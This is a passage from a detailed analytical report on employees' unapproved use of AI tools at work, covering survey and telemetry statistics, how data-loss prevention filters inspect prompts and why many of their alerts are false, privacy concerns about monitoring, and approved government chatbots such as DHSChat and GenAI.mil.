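
The share of users with personal accounts therefore fell sharply, while the number of people using them rose by about 80%. A security team could truthfully report either result. The falling share suggests that employers are catching up, but the rising number matters more for how much data reaches accounts they don't control.

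These are percentages of AI users, and Netskope found that only 15% of people in the average organisation used AI apps in a given month. If 47% of those users used a personal account, that is about 7% of all staff, far below the half that BlackFog reports.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives much higher figures for almost the same period. The American telecoms company compiles the report each year from the data of nearly a hundred contributors, including security companies and law enforcement agencies. It found that 45% of employees used AI on their work devices at least once every 15 days, up from 15% in the previous edition. Among AI users, 67% used non-corporate accounts, down from 72%.

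| | Netskope | Verizon |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI | 15% in a month | 45% at least every 15 days |
| AI users on personal or non-corporate accounts | 47% | 67% |
| Rough share of all employees using such accounts | 7% | 30% |

The last row assumes that each company's account figure applies to the users in its first row, which neither company confirms. The same method gives an estimate of about 11% for Verizon's previous year. The share of users on outside accounts then fell while the number of such users rose, as it did among Netskope's customers.

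The gap between Verizon's and Netskope's figures is hard to explain because Verizon does not say how it combined its contributors' AI data. Netskope reports figures for an average organisation. Verizon may have pooled employees from many organisations, in which case a few large companies with many programmers could raise the total. Netskope's customers have also paid for software to control cloud apps, and may be more likely than other employers to provide managed accounts.

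Neither company's account figures show whether employers had approved the use. Employers may have allowed some personal accounts and may not have allowed some work accounts, such as the one at Vercel.

Verizon also measured unapproved use more directly, finding that in the average company, more than 15% of users had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers. These small add-ons can, for example, summarise an open page. Many collect information about the pages a person visits, including pages on the company's internal sites, so data can leave the company without anyone pasting it into a chatbot.

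### How 45% became a figure for shadow AI

Verizon's 45% figure covers all regular AI use on work devices. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) adds "authorized or not" after "regular users of AI", so the figure includes employees who use only their company's own chatbot.

The summary at the top of Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) wrongly gives 45% as the level of "unapproved 'shadow AI'". Further down, the release correctly describes the rise from 15% to 45% as a rise in frequent use of AI tools.

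Others made the same mistake, perhaps because they relied on that summary. Verdict, a business technology site, reported that the share of employees using shadow AI had risen from 15% to 45%. LayerX, which sells browser security software, wrote that shadow AI had tripled to 45% of the workforce. It argued that bans don't work because companies that banned public AI tools in 2023 "still appear in the 45% figure". But Verizon does not report which companies in its data had banned these tools.

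The rough 30% estimate would be a better figure to quote from Verizon's data, if quoted with the warning that some of those accounts may have had approval.

LayerX found in 2025 that 71.6% of access to generative AI tools went through non-corporate accounts. This is close to Verizon's result, although LayerX counts visits and Verizon counts people. In 2026 Akamai reported that nearly half of companies' AI use bypasses corporate security. Akamai's spokesman on the subject, Or Eshed, co-founded LayerX, so the two companies' figures may not be independent.

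### Violations per prompt

Netskope also counts policy violations involving AI apps. The average organisation had 223 a month, twice as many as a year earlier. Source code accounted for 42% of them, regulated data such as health and financial records for 32%, and intellectual property for 16%. Contracts like those in the CISA case belong to the last group.

Monthly prompts grew much faster than violations over the same year, from 3,000 to 18,000. If violations doubled to 223 a month, there were about 112 a month at the start, or 3.7 for every 100 prompts. By the end there were 1.2 for every 100, so the detected rate fell by about two thirds. This is a rough measure, since some violations come from uploaded files and one long prompt may set off several alerts.

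The share of AI users who commit violations also fell. Netskope says that 3% now do so in an average month. The number of violators doubled while the number of AI users tripled, so the share must have been about 4.5% a year earlier.

Netskope warns that the detected violations understate the problem. Half of organisations have no enforceable data protection policies for AI apps, so their employees may be sending sensitive data without anyone noticing. This is a good reason to think the real number is above 223. It explains the falling rate less convincingly, because organisations without such policies presumably missed violations the year before too. For the rate to have stayed at 3.7%, the average organisation would have had about 670 violations a month. About 450 of those would have had to go unnoticed, on top of any that its software already missed.

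The move to managed accounts may explain some of the fall. A company may forbid employees from pasting a contract into a personal ChatGPT account but allow them to paste it into the company's account. People who use AI more may also send more short follow-up prompts, such as "make it shorter", that contain no new data. Netskope has not published the figures needed to tell these explanations apart from poor detection.

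Violations are also spread very unevenly among organisations. The worst quarter averaged 2,100 a month, involving 13% of their AI users. Verizon writes that many of its contributors see the same pattern inside organisations, where a small group of people commits a large share of all policy violations. If the same is true of AI violations alone, an employer could do more by talking to a few dozen people than by sending a memo to all staff.

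### Is it pressure?

Wearn blamed shadow AI on pressure to move faster and not on carelessness. The surveys support him better about carelessness than about pressure.

Many people who use unapproved tools seem to know they are risky. In BlackFog's survey, 60% agreed that using them is worth the security risks if it helps people "work faster or meet deadlines". TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work* describes a survey by Cybernews, a security news site, in which 89% of workers associated AI with risks. People who accept a risk they have thought about are not obviously careless, though they may still underestimate it.

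BlackFog's statement combines two motives, because an employee facing a deadline could agree with it and so could one who wants to finish early. People also tend to agree with survey statements. The 60% therefore shows that many workers value speed, but not how many feel pressed for time.

BlackFog also found that 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company provides no approved option. Some people would presumably stop if they had one, but an approved tool may not be good enough. PagerDuty found that 44% had used AI to get around the limitations of tools their company had approved. Netskope reports that a growing number of people switch between personal and managed accounts, and takes this as a sign that the managed ones lack features or convenience.

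Habit probably plays a large part too. Of the people in PagerDuty's survey who had used AI for work, 89% had first brought a tool to work after using it in their personal lives. They gave these reasons, and could choose more than one:

- They saw clear ways that AI could make them more efficient (45%).
- AI had become more widely accepted at their workplace (43%).
- Their role or responsibilities had changed (40%).
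- Their organisation had formally approved or introduced AI tools (40%).

The list covers both approved and unapproved tools, so it doesn't isolate the reasons for breaking a rule. But it describes people bringing in familiar tools they expect to help, and deadlines are not among the reasons PagerDuty reports.

Convenience was also a motive in 60% of the breaches that Verizon classes as insiders misusing their legitimate access. Verizon's example is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Most of these breaches need not involve AI, but the behaviour is much like pasting a contract into a personal chatbot account. LayerX calls breaches in this category "malicious insider breaches", although Verizon says that people like the employee in its example weren't specifically acting with malicious intent.

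Pressure and convenience can be hard to tell apart. The employee who sends files home may find it easier than using the company laptop, or may have too much work to finish in the office. If Wearn's explanation is right, people with heavier workloads should break AI rules more often than their colleagues. None of these surveys reports that comparison, so his explanation is plausible but largely untested.

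The Melbourne study offers some support for Raicu's view that organisations have promoted AI without teaching people about it. Only 47% of employees in the study reported any training or education in AI or a related field, and about half thought they could use AI effectively. PagerDuty's respondents were more confident, and 72% believed they understood how to use AI for their jobs better than the team managing it at their company. They may be right about their own jobs, but people can know how to get a good summary out of a chatbot without knowing what the provider does with the document.

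### Why people hide it

Pressure and convenience explain why people use AI but not why they keep quiet about it. An employee in a hurry could still ask for approval, or at least tell a manager afterwards.

According to HRD's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work*, 57% of employees in the Melbourne study had not been open about their use of AI. This includes people who passed off AI-generated work as their own, who may have used an approved tool.

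Embarrassment is a common reason. Jobs and Skills Australia cites a survey by Slack, the workplace messaging company, in which people's main reasons for hiding AI use were that it felt like cheating and that they feared looking lazy or less competent. In a Microsoft survey that the agency also cites, 19% said using generative AI for work felt like cheating. People who feel this way have a reason not to ask for approval, even when they would get it.

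*Employees are using AI at work but hiding it from their bosses* (Braun, 2025) reports that nearly one in three workers keep their AI use secret from their employer, some of them for a "secret advantage" over their peers. An approved tool would remove that advantage, because their peers would get the tool too.

Wakefield asked people who used AI for work why they might hide it. A third said they would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers or leaders, 30% because company policies were restrictive, and 29% because they were not sure whether their use was allowed. Clearer rules would most help those who were unsure, but might do little for people who want to avoid scrutiny. Of all respondents, 39% said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk being told they couldn't, so most people may be willing to ask.

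Two surveys suggest that workers at larger companies are more open about using AI, but also more likely to use it in ways they think are forbidden. Fusion found that 83% of white-collar workers at Australian organisations with over 5,000 employees were open with their employers about using AI, against 57% at small businesses. PagerDuty found that 72% of AI users at companies with 1,500 employees or more had done something they believed was against policy, compared with 60% at smaller ones. These findings could both be true if large employers forbid more but their staff talk about AI more freely.

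### Executives

Senior people are more willing than their staff to take the risk, according to BlackFog. Among presidents and top executives, 69% put speed before privacy or security, as did 66% of directors and senior vice presidents, compared with 38% of junior executives and 37% of administrative staff.

The Cybernews survey asked about behaviour rather than opinions and found a similar pattern, with 93% of executives and senior managers using unapproved AI tools, compared with 73% of managers and 62% of professionals. In PagerDuty's survey, 46% of senior leaders said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk a refusal, compared with 39% overall.

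Neither BlackFog's press release nor TechRadar's article gives the number of executives these percentages are based on. Online surveys usually reach few executives, and people sometimes exaggerate their job titles, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Executives may also use more unapproved AI because they use more AI overall. PagerDuty found that 90% of senior leaders used AI at least occasionally in their personal lives, compared with 64% of mid-level managers and below.

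The meaning of "unapproved" is also less clear for top executives. A chief executive may have the authority to approve a tool and see no need to ask anyone. Gottumukkala asked for permission, so he was more careful on this point than many of the executives in these surveys.

In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents believed that their company had different AI rules for leaders or applied the rules to them differently. Among senior leaders, 78% believed this. These results give some support to critics of "rules that bend for leadership", but they measure beliefs, not how companies actually apply their rules. They also don't show that staff break rules because their leaders do.

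Managers sometimes encourage unapproved use. Cybernews found that 57% of the direct managers of people using unapproved tools supported the practice. In BlackFog's survey, 21% of employees thought their employer would "turn a blind eye" as long as the work was done on time. An employee whose manager supports using a tool might reasonably think it is approved, even though a security department would call it shadow AI.

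### What surveys and telemetry miss

People may not answer surveys truthfully about breaking rules, even anonymously, and some don't know what the rules are. Surveys also tend to ask whether someone has ever done something. In PagerDuty's survey, 31% of respondents said they had entered confidential company documents or strategies into a public AI tool, but someone who did this once in 2023 counts the same as someone who does it every morning. This is one reason the figure is far above Netskope's 3% of AI users with a violation in a given month.

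Telemetry from work computers misses AI use on personal devices. Half of PagerDuty's respondents had used a personal device to complete work with AI. If an employee photographs a contract with a phone and asks ChatGPT to summarise it, the employer's software will usually record nothing. Telemetry can also miss activity on the work computer itself. LayerX, which sells browser monitoring, says that it typically reveals two to three times as much shadow AI as data loss prevention (DLP) software does.

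Telemetry can also overcount. Someone who plans a holiday with a personal ChatGPT account during a lunch break appears in the data as a personal account user, even though they have sent the provider none of their employer's information. Neither Netskope nor Verizon says how much of the personal account use in its data was for work.

The two methods also produce different results on what data people share. Source code is the most common type in both Netskope's and Verizon's records of violations. In PagerDuty's survey it came last, at 23%, behind emails, meeting notes, customer data and confidential documents. But the survey excluded IT and technology staff, who handle most of the code, and DLP software may not be set up to detect ordinary emails. An employer who relied only on the telemetry might focus on programmers and overlook the people who handle contracts.

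Surveys and telemetry both show that AI use at work is growing quickly and that much of it happens outside the employer's control. The Melbourne study suggests that a little over a quarter of all employees have broken an AI policy, and Verizon's data suggests that about 30% regularly use AI through non-corporate accounts. The estimates are broadly similar when both are calculated as shares of all employees, though this may be partly luck because they measure different acts. Netskope's 7% is much lower, but in a company of 5,000 people it would still mean about 350 using personal AI accounts every month.

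## Can data-loss prevention stop the leaks?

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software can stop some leaks. It works best on files and numbers with a recognisable form, sent from employer-managed computers. It is much less reliable when employees paraphrase confidential information. Because most prompts are harmless, even a fairly accurate filter can raise more false alerts than real ones.

### How DLP handles a prompt

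Suppose an employee pastes part of a contract into ChatGPT. DLP software can inspect the text in four places:

- **On the device.** A program on the laptop checks files as the employee copies or uploads them, even when the laptop is outside the office.
- **In the browser.** The browser checks a prompt before encrypting and sending it.
- **At a network gateway.** The employer routes web traffic through a server that inspects it. The server has to decrypt the traffic first, which usually means installing the employer's own security certificate on each device. Otherwise it can tell which site the employee is visiting but can't read the prompt.
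- **In a cloud service.** The employer's email, file storage or AI service checks what staff put into it.

These checks can work together. Microsoft, which sells DLP software called Purview, promotes its browser and network checks as additions to its older ones for devices, email and cloud services. *Technical notes*, a practitioner's blog post, follows a prompt through the browser version:

1. An administrator writes a rule, such as one against sending card numbers to ChatGPT, and Purview passes it to the Edge browser on managed laptops.
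2. The employee types or pastes a prompt.
3. Edge checks the text against the rule before sending it.
4. If the text breaks no rule, it goes to ChatGPT as usual.
5. If it breaks a rule, Edge blocks it and shows the employee a notice.
6. Edge reports the event to Purview, where the security team can investigate.

The administrator can instead let the prompt through and only log it. According to Microsoft's *New advanced data protection for BYOD and AI in Edge for Business* (2025), the software considers the "risk-level of the user" as well as the text when deciding how to handle a prompt.

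Other systems change the prompt, or warn the employee and let them decide whether to send it. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that the payments company PayPal built for its AI traffic. For projects with sensitive data, the gateway can block a request or redact part of it. It can also replace real details with realistic substitutes, then put the originals back into the model's answer. Redaction can spoil the task, since a model can't apply an age limit to a date of birth that the filter has masked.

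If the check does not finish, PayPal's gateway does not send the request. This protects the data, but a fault in the filter can stop people from working.

### Four ways to recognise sensitive text

The simplest method is to search for patterns. A payment card number usually has 16 digits, and a program can calculate the last digit from the others, so it can rule out most random numbers. CISA relies on this kind of rule. Tenable's *CISA SCuBA M365 Defender v1.5.0.audit* reproduces CISA's requirement that federal agencies block card, taxpayer and Social Security numbers, and CISA's *BOD 25-01* makes such requirements mandatory for agencies' Microsoft 365 systems. A contracting document may contain none of those numbers, so the agency has to define other sensitive information for itself.

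Most numbers are less distinctive than card numbers. Priyadarshini and Ghanem (2026) point out in *ASIRF* that ten digits may be a phone number in one text and an account number in another. An employer can avoid some of the guesswork by uploading a list of real values, such as its employee IDs, for the software to match exactly. Microsoft calls this exact data match.

The software can also easily detect document markings, such as the phrase "for official use only" (FOUO) in the text or a label stored in the file. This works only if somebody marked the document. Microsoft warns that when old files have no classification, protection policies "have nothing to act on". An employee who copies two paragraphs from the middle of a contract may also leave the marking behind. A training slide that explains FOUO would trigger the rule by mistake. Agencies that switch to the controlled unclassified information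 (CUI) marking need to update their rules.

Fingerprinting recognises a known document by its pattern of words. In an example from Microsoft, a company uploads a blank patent form so that the software can spot completed copies. A contracting office could do the same with its standard statement of work. According to Microsoft's *Implement document fingerprinting*, the method misses password-protected files, files that contain only images and files that lack text from the original form. Editing a footer or saving in a newer file format can prevent a 100% match, so Microsoft also offers partial matching for altered copies.

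A classifier based on a language model tries to judge what the text means. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) gave a model a 106-line policy in ordinary language, with definitions and 12 examples. The model decided whether to allow each prompt, block it or send it for review. For example, it could block a prompt containing a working password but allow one with an obvious placeholder. Half of the checks took less than 0.7 seconds, and one in twenty took more than 2.4 seconds.

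*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) points out that sending documents to a cloud-based classifier creates the same exposure that DLP is supposed to prevent. PayPal runs its detection model on its own systems for this reason.

### Why a summary is harder to catch than the file

Suppose an FOUO contract describes a plan to replace the firewalls in forty offices by March. If an employee uploads the file, the marking goes with it. But the employee might instead type, "Help me explain to my boss why forty of our offices will have outdated firewalls until March." That sentence has no marking or telltale number and shares few words with the contract, yet it could be more useful to an attacker than most of the contract's pages.

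*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tests this problem on 514 human-written texts, mostly emails from Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as Secretary of State. It lists 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from the texts and marks which ones broke a security policy. A keyword search would be unlikely to flag, for example, an email in which an Enron employee asks about financing an apartment complex without personal guarantees from the investors.

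The researchers then asked language models to remove the sensitive facts. Masking words and phrases removed only about 36% to 52% of them, depending on the model. The most thorough method had GPT-5-mini rewrite each text twice. This removed 80.9% of the sensitive facts but preserved only 37.6% of the harmless ones, so an employee might no longer get a useful answer.

These figures don't translate directly into detection rates, because removing every clue is harder than raising an alert, which needs only one clue. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

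A closer match is the search for "deliberative" text in US government records. This is internal discussion before a decision, which agencies may withhold from the public, and it is sensitive because of its meaning. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) reports that the best earlier classifiers found 78% of deliberative sentences in the easiest batch of documents and 60% in the hardest.

### What researchers have measured

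A filter's accuracy depends heavily on the text. OpenAI's free Privacy Filter finds personal details and passwords and is small enough to run on a laptop. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports very good results on a standard set of synthetic texts, but much weaker ones on short examples that give no clue to what a number or name refers to. Priyadarshini and Ghanem tested the same filter on synthetic finance and healthcare texts, which probably included many kinds of information outside the filter's eight categories.

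| Tested by | Text | Sensitive text found | Flagged text that was sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Bourcy and colleagues | Standard personal-data test | 98% | 94% |
| de Bourcy and colleagues | Passwords and keys in code | 97% | 75% |
| de Bourcy and colleagues | Short examples, with a clue first | 86% | 95% |
| de Bourcy and colleagues | Short examples, without a clue | 58% | 82% |
| Priyadarshini and Ghanem | Finance | 27% | 68% |
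| Priyadarshini and Ghanem | Healthcare | 21% | 73% |

The two groups report different results even on the standard test, where Priyadarshini and Ghanem found that the filter caught 80%. OpenAI's researchers left out data types that the filter has no category for, which may explain much of the gap. They describe the filter as one layer of protection, not a guarantee of compliance.

Priyadarshini and Ghanem's system, ASIRF, looks up definitions of what is sensitive in a particular field and gives them to a language model. With the best-performing model, it found 80% of the sensitive finance text and 76% of the sensitive healthcare text, but only 51% of what it flagged in finance and 60% in healthcare was sensitive. An employer can therefore adapt a filter to its own secrets without retraining it, but may get many more false alarms.

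PolicyGuard did better, but on an easier kind of test. In a set of 927 prompts, it stopped 96.5% of the sensitive ones and wrongly stopped 3.0% of the harmless ones. Park and colleagues, who work for Amazon and OpenAI, generated the prompts synthetically. More than a quarter of the sensitive prompts in their full dataset were attempts to manipulate the classifier, so the 96.5% does not measure leaks alone. Of the 13 sensitive prompts it missed, four contained unmarked confidential business information, much like the firewall question.

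The choice of model also made a large difference. With the same policy, three other models stopped 64%, 86% and 90% of the sensitive prompts. The paper's abstract gives a range of 86.4% to 96.5% "across four different LLMs", which leaves out the 64% result.

Older tools often flag a lot of harmless text along with the sensitive text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used tool for finding personal data, on tutoring sessions full of ordinary numbers. Presidio found about 75% of the personal details, but only about 25% of what it flagged was personal data. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the second figure was 93%. *Argus* (2025) reports a similar problem with scanners that look for passwords in code. On ten popular GitHub projects, one scanner raised 370 false alarms and another 635.

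None of these tests used real employee prompts. Park and colleagues say companies' logs are unavailable to researchers because of the privacy concerns their system is meant to address. PayPal does use its filter on real traffic, but Sasidharan and colleagues give no error rates. They say only that accuracy varies by type of data and that DLP "reduces exposure rather than guaranteeing" that nothing sensitive gets out.

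### Why most alerts can be false

A hypothetical organisation sends 18,000 prompts a month, Netskope's figure for its average customer, and 1% of them contain sensitive data. Its filter catches 90% of the sensitive prompts and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

- There are 180 sensitive prompts, so the filter raises 162 true alerts and misses 18.
- There are 17,820 harmless prompts, so it raises about 356 false alerts.
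- Of roughly 518 alerts, 162 are right, or 31%.

Fewer than one in three alerts is for a sensitive prompt, even though the filter correctly passes 98% of harmless ones. Harmless prompts outnumber sensitive ones by 99 to 1, so the 2% that the filter wrongly flags outnumber the sensitive prompts it catches.

| What changes | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 162 | 356 | 31% |
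| Detection rises to 99% | 178 | 356 | 33% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.5% | 162 | 89 | 65% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.2% | 162 | 36 | 82% |
| Only 0.1% of prompts are sensitive | 16 | 360 | 4% |

Better detection lets fewer leaks through but barely changes the share of alerts that are correct. Reducing false alarms raises that share much more. If an analyst spends five minutes on each alert, the original filter creates about 43 hours of work a month, and the one with a 0.2% false-alarm rate creates about 17. These figures assume that 1% of prompts are sensitive, but nobody knows the real share.

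The same arithmetic makes PolicyGuard's results look less impressive. About 40% of its test prompts were sensitive, so 95% of its blocks were correct. At the same error rates, an organisation with 1% sensitive prompts would get about 174 true alerts for every 535 false ones, so only a quarter of its alerts would be correct.

Evidence from a working system also suggests that false alerts are common. *ADR* (2026) describes software that monitors companies' AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Human analysts judged 49% of its alerts to be false. Another 17% were real but not malicious, mostly from internal security testing, and 34% were real problems, most often exposed passwords or keys. The comparison with data-loss prevention is rough because the software is also designed to detect attacks.

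An organisation can vary its response depending on how sure it is that a prompt contains sensitive data. It might block a card number that matches its customer list, warn an employee who seems to be pasting a contract, and only log weaker suspicions. Blocking everything the filter flagged in the original example would stop 356 harmless prompts a month, and staff would soon look for a way around the filter.

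### Why alerts did not stop the CISA uploads

According to the officials who spoke to Politico, CISA's sensors flagged Gottumukkala's uploads, but the documents still reached ChatGPT. A security team can take hours to investigate an alert, but to prevent a leak, the software has to block the upload before it finishes, usually without a person checking its decision.

Documents marked FOUO should be among the easiest to block, provided that the software can read them. There are several plausible reasons why the alerts did not stop these ones:

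- CISA may have set its software to log such uploads without blocking them.
- The exception may have removed the block on ChatGPT for Gottumukkala and left only monitoring in place.
- The sensors may have examined a copy of the traffic, or checked it later, when they could no longer stop anything.

The second explanation seems most likely, because CISA says it blocks ChatGPT by default and that he used it "with DHS controls in place". If so, the exception removed the block on the whole site and left no other block in place. The agency could have let him use ChatGPT but blocked uploads marked FOUO.

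Limits in the available technology may have contributed to the leaks. According to a Microsoft notice, the company's tool for blocking sensitive prompts in the browser was still in preview in summer 2025, with general release planned for November. But Microsoft and its competitors already sold other data-loss prevention tools that could block sensitive data in particular applications. Nobody has reported which product CISA used.

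### What DLP can't inspect

DLP covers only the places where an employer has installed it, so it usually misses what employees send from their own phones.

Even on a work laptop, coverage may be narrow. The browser check that Microsoft describes works in recent versions of Edge on managed Windows computers. It covers four consumer services (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Copilot) and sends people who try another browser back to Edge. Microsoft says it will add more services, but Netskope tracks more than 1,600 generative AI apps.

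AI features inside other software are harder to cover. Someone who clicks "summarise" in a document reader may send the text to an AI provider without visiting a chatbot's website. A rule that covers only chatgpt.com would also miss traffic to api.openai.com, which software uses to reach OpenAI's models. Netskope found that 70% of organisations connect to that address.

AI agents add to the problem because they can read files and send data without an employee pasting anything. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains that a network monitor may detect an encrypted connection to an AI provider but not which program opened it. A list of installed software won't reveal a home-made agent either, because a short script has no installer. Models that run entirely on the laptop create no outside traffic, though in that case the data may not have left the laptop.

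Canale and Soulis built a tool that looks for agents on Windows computers. It detected all 12 of their test agents in most runs on one machine, but it scanned just after the agents started. In a separate test, a scan at a random moment detected an intermittently active agent only about a third of the time. The tool identifies which agents are running but not what data they send, so it would complement DLP rather than replace it.

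PayPal gives its developers and applications internal credentials that work only through its gateway. Programs that use the gateway never hold an AI provider's key, and the company can inspect their requests in one place. An employee with a personal account or key could still bypass the gateway.

### The objection to monitoring employees

DLP can require an employer's software to scan everything staff type into a chatbot. On a work computer, that might include a question about an illness, a pregnancy or a dispute with a manager. False alerts make the intrusion worse because a human reviewer could then read harmless prompts, about 356 a month in the illustrative example.

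The employer may also find new uses for the records. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has warned about this "function creep", according to Global Relay, a company that sells software for archiving business communications. Logs collected to stop leaks could later help a manager judge who works hard enough or relies too much on AI. Staff have a further reason to worry if the system assigns each person a risk level.

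Other people's privacy is at stake too. The 2,031 people whose details a temporary worker in New South Wales uploaded to ChatGPT had no say, and blocking the upload would have protected them. The ICO (2023) says the law does not prevent monitoring, but that "business interests must never be prioritised over the privacy of their workers". Monitoring must be necessary and proportionate. The ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* adds that employers must tell staff why they monitor emails and messages, and must assess the risks before they start.

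Other countries set different conditions. Canale and Soulis explain that French employers with at least 50 staff must consult their works council before introducing a way to monitor employees. They also argue that employers in the EU should not rely on employees' consent, which is rarely freely given. A company can usually cite its legitimate interest in security instead, but a public authority carrying out its official tasks needs another legal basis.

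Their own tool avoids reading prompts and files. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice about the company's AI policy but blocks nothing. They contrast this with Microsoft's tool for finding AI agents, whose deployment guidance says that users "are not notified or affected". But even a list of tools can become intrusive, because hourly scans build up a record of when each person uses an agent.

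An employer that wants to catch contracts or customer records in prompts has to inspect some of their content. But it can run the check on the employee's laptop, record which rule a prompt broke without storing the whole prompt, and limit who may see that record. This makes false alerts harder to investigate because the reviewer can't see the full text. That may be acceptable for a card number, but someone will probably have to read the text if the alert is for a suspected summary of a contract.

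## Do approved tools, bans and policies work?

Of the three remedies, approved tools have the best evidence, though most of it is correlational. Bans limit which AI apps people use on work computers but not on their phones. Nearly every large company has a written policy, yet nearly half of security leaders at such companies say sensitive data has leaked through AI tools. DHS had an approved chatbot, a ban and written rules in summer 2025.

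### Approved tools

An employee who wants a contract summarised will probably find a chatbot to do it. If the employer provides one, the contract can stay on a system that the employer runs or has a vendor agreement for. An approved tool doesn't have to recognise sensitive text, so it also covers the reworded secrets that data-loss prevention (DLP) software tends to miss. The main objection is that employees may keep using personal accounts.

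DHSChat is a good example of an approved tool. Boyce announced in December 2024 that DHS was launching it for the roughly 19,000 employees at its headquarters and for pilot users in ten of its agencies. It works much like ChatGPT but keeps what people enter inside federal networks. GovExec (2024) quotes Boyce as saying that staff could therefore use it with non-public data, and that he hoped to add a way to search the department's own policies.

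In June 2025 the whole Coast Guard got access to DHSChat. Murray told members they could use it for FOUO documents, personal information and controlled unclassified information (CUI) with "no special designations". They could upload up to 20 documents and share a workspace with up to ten colleagues. A Coast Guard contracting officer could therefore have summarised an FOUO contract in DHSChat the same summer Gottumukkala was using ChatGPT.

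Those features need their own rules. Twenty contracting papers in one workspace may reveal more together than any one does alone. Coffman raised the same concern about public tools. The DHS directive on FOUO material also limits sharing to people who need the information for their work, and some of the ten colleagues may not qualify.

### What federal staff can use now

The choice of approved tools has grown since 2025. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff a special version of Google's Gemini. It is cleared for CUI, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The Pentagon later added ChatGPT and Grok. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT was added for unclassified work at the end of August 2026, after months of security testing.

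Civilian agencies can use USAi, a shared platform run by the General Services Administration (GSA) that offers models from several companies. Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, said in a webinar that the agency does the "boring work" of buying and testing so that other agencies "can just rapidly turn the key", according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). Agencies can also buy the FedRAMP version of ChatGPT Enterprise, which began offering OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, according to Kelley's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026).

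An approved tool may still not be approved for every document. In August 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services published a privacy assessment for making ChatGPT available to its staff (HHS, 2025). Its rules barred staff from entering personal information, controlled unclassified information (CUI), internal deliberations or "procurement-sensitive information".

| Tool | Date of the rule | Sensitive data |
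|---|---|---|
| DHSChat | June 2025 | FOUO, personal information, and CUI without special designations |
| ChatGPT at HHS | August 2025 | No CUI, personal information or procurement-sensitive information |
| Gemini on GenAI.mil | December 2025 | CUI |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | August 2026 | Approved for unclassified work |

Under these rules, DHS employees could put an unpublished contract into their department's chatbot, but HHS employees could not. Advice to use an approved tool is therefore incomplete unless the employer also says what the tool is approved for.

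New charges could lead agencies to ration their approved AI tools, which could push staff back to free personal accounts, though there is no sign yet of this happening. USAi was free from its launch in August 2025 until September 2026, when GSA introduced a platform fee and usage charges. OpenAI's new federal deal, which runs through 2028, also charges by use (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). OpenAI's earlier offer cost an agency $1 for a year.

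### Do approved tools replace personal accounts?

The evidence vendors cite most readily comes from Netskope's customers. As the share of AI users with employer-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%, the share with personal accounts fell, but the share switching between the two rose from 4% to 9%.

This correlation is consistent with approved tools working, but doesn't show that they do. The number of AI users also tripled. If most of the new users started on managed accounts, the personal share would have fallen even if nobody gave up a personal account. Employers that buy managed accounts may also block personal ones or train their staff, and the figures don't separate these effects.

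A company that hands out licences in stages could get a better answer by choosing at random which teams go first. If personal use fell faster in those teams than in teams still waiting, the licences would probably be the reason.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) adds some independent evidence from a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. They worked in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. The researchers compared workers in the same occupation whose employers had handled AI differently, adjusting for age, gender and experience.

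| What the employer had done | Workers who had used a chatbot for work |
|---|---|
| None of the steps below | 41% |
| Provided an enterprise chatbot | 57% |
| Provided training | 69% |
| Encouraged use | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Two in five workers had used chatbots at work with no encouragement, tool or training from their employer, so waiting to provide a tool does not keep AI out of the workplace. But the 16-point gap between the first two rows suggests that providing an enterprise chatbot also leads more people to use one. If the original users kept using their personal accounts, total AI use would rise without any reduction in shadow AI. The table doesn't show whether this happened, because it doesn't record which accounts people used.

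Many employees seem to use both free public AI tools and ones their employer provides. Canale and Soulis cite the University of Melbourne and KPMG study, in which 70% of employees who used AI chose free public tools and 42% used employer-provided ones. Those add up to 112%, so at least 12% must have used both.

Paterson, the Harmonic Security executive who called for urgent controls after the CISA story, reported six months later on his company's analysis of nearly two million minutes of workplace AI use (*Employees Are Misusing AI tools at Work*, 2026). The analysis found that people largely bring the same tasks to whichever tool they have open, whether it is paid or free, their employer's or their own. Legal staff accounted for only 3.6% of the use on personal accounts, while sales and marketing staff accounted for 28.6%.

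If this is right, data handling isn't why employees choose personal accounts, so making the approved tool open by default might achieve more than explaining how the two differ.

One of the article's figures needs correcting. Paterson first writes that 64% of the time people spend on personal AI tools at work is for business. He later writes that 64% of business use takes place on personal accounts, and concludes that companies governing only corporate accounts are "governing a minority of where work actually happens". These are different claims, and the second doesn't fit his other numbers:

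- Business accounts for 74.6% of all AI use at work but only 64% of use on personal accounts. Even if every minute on enterprise accounts were for business, personal accounts could carry at most about 61% of business use.
- Employees also do 45.6% of their personal AI activity on enterprise accounts. If the use that the company classed as ambiguous splits the same way, personal accounts carry only about a third of business use.

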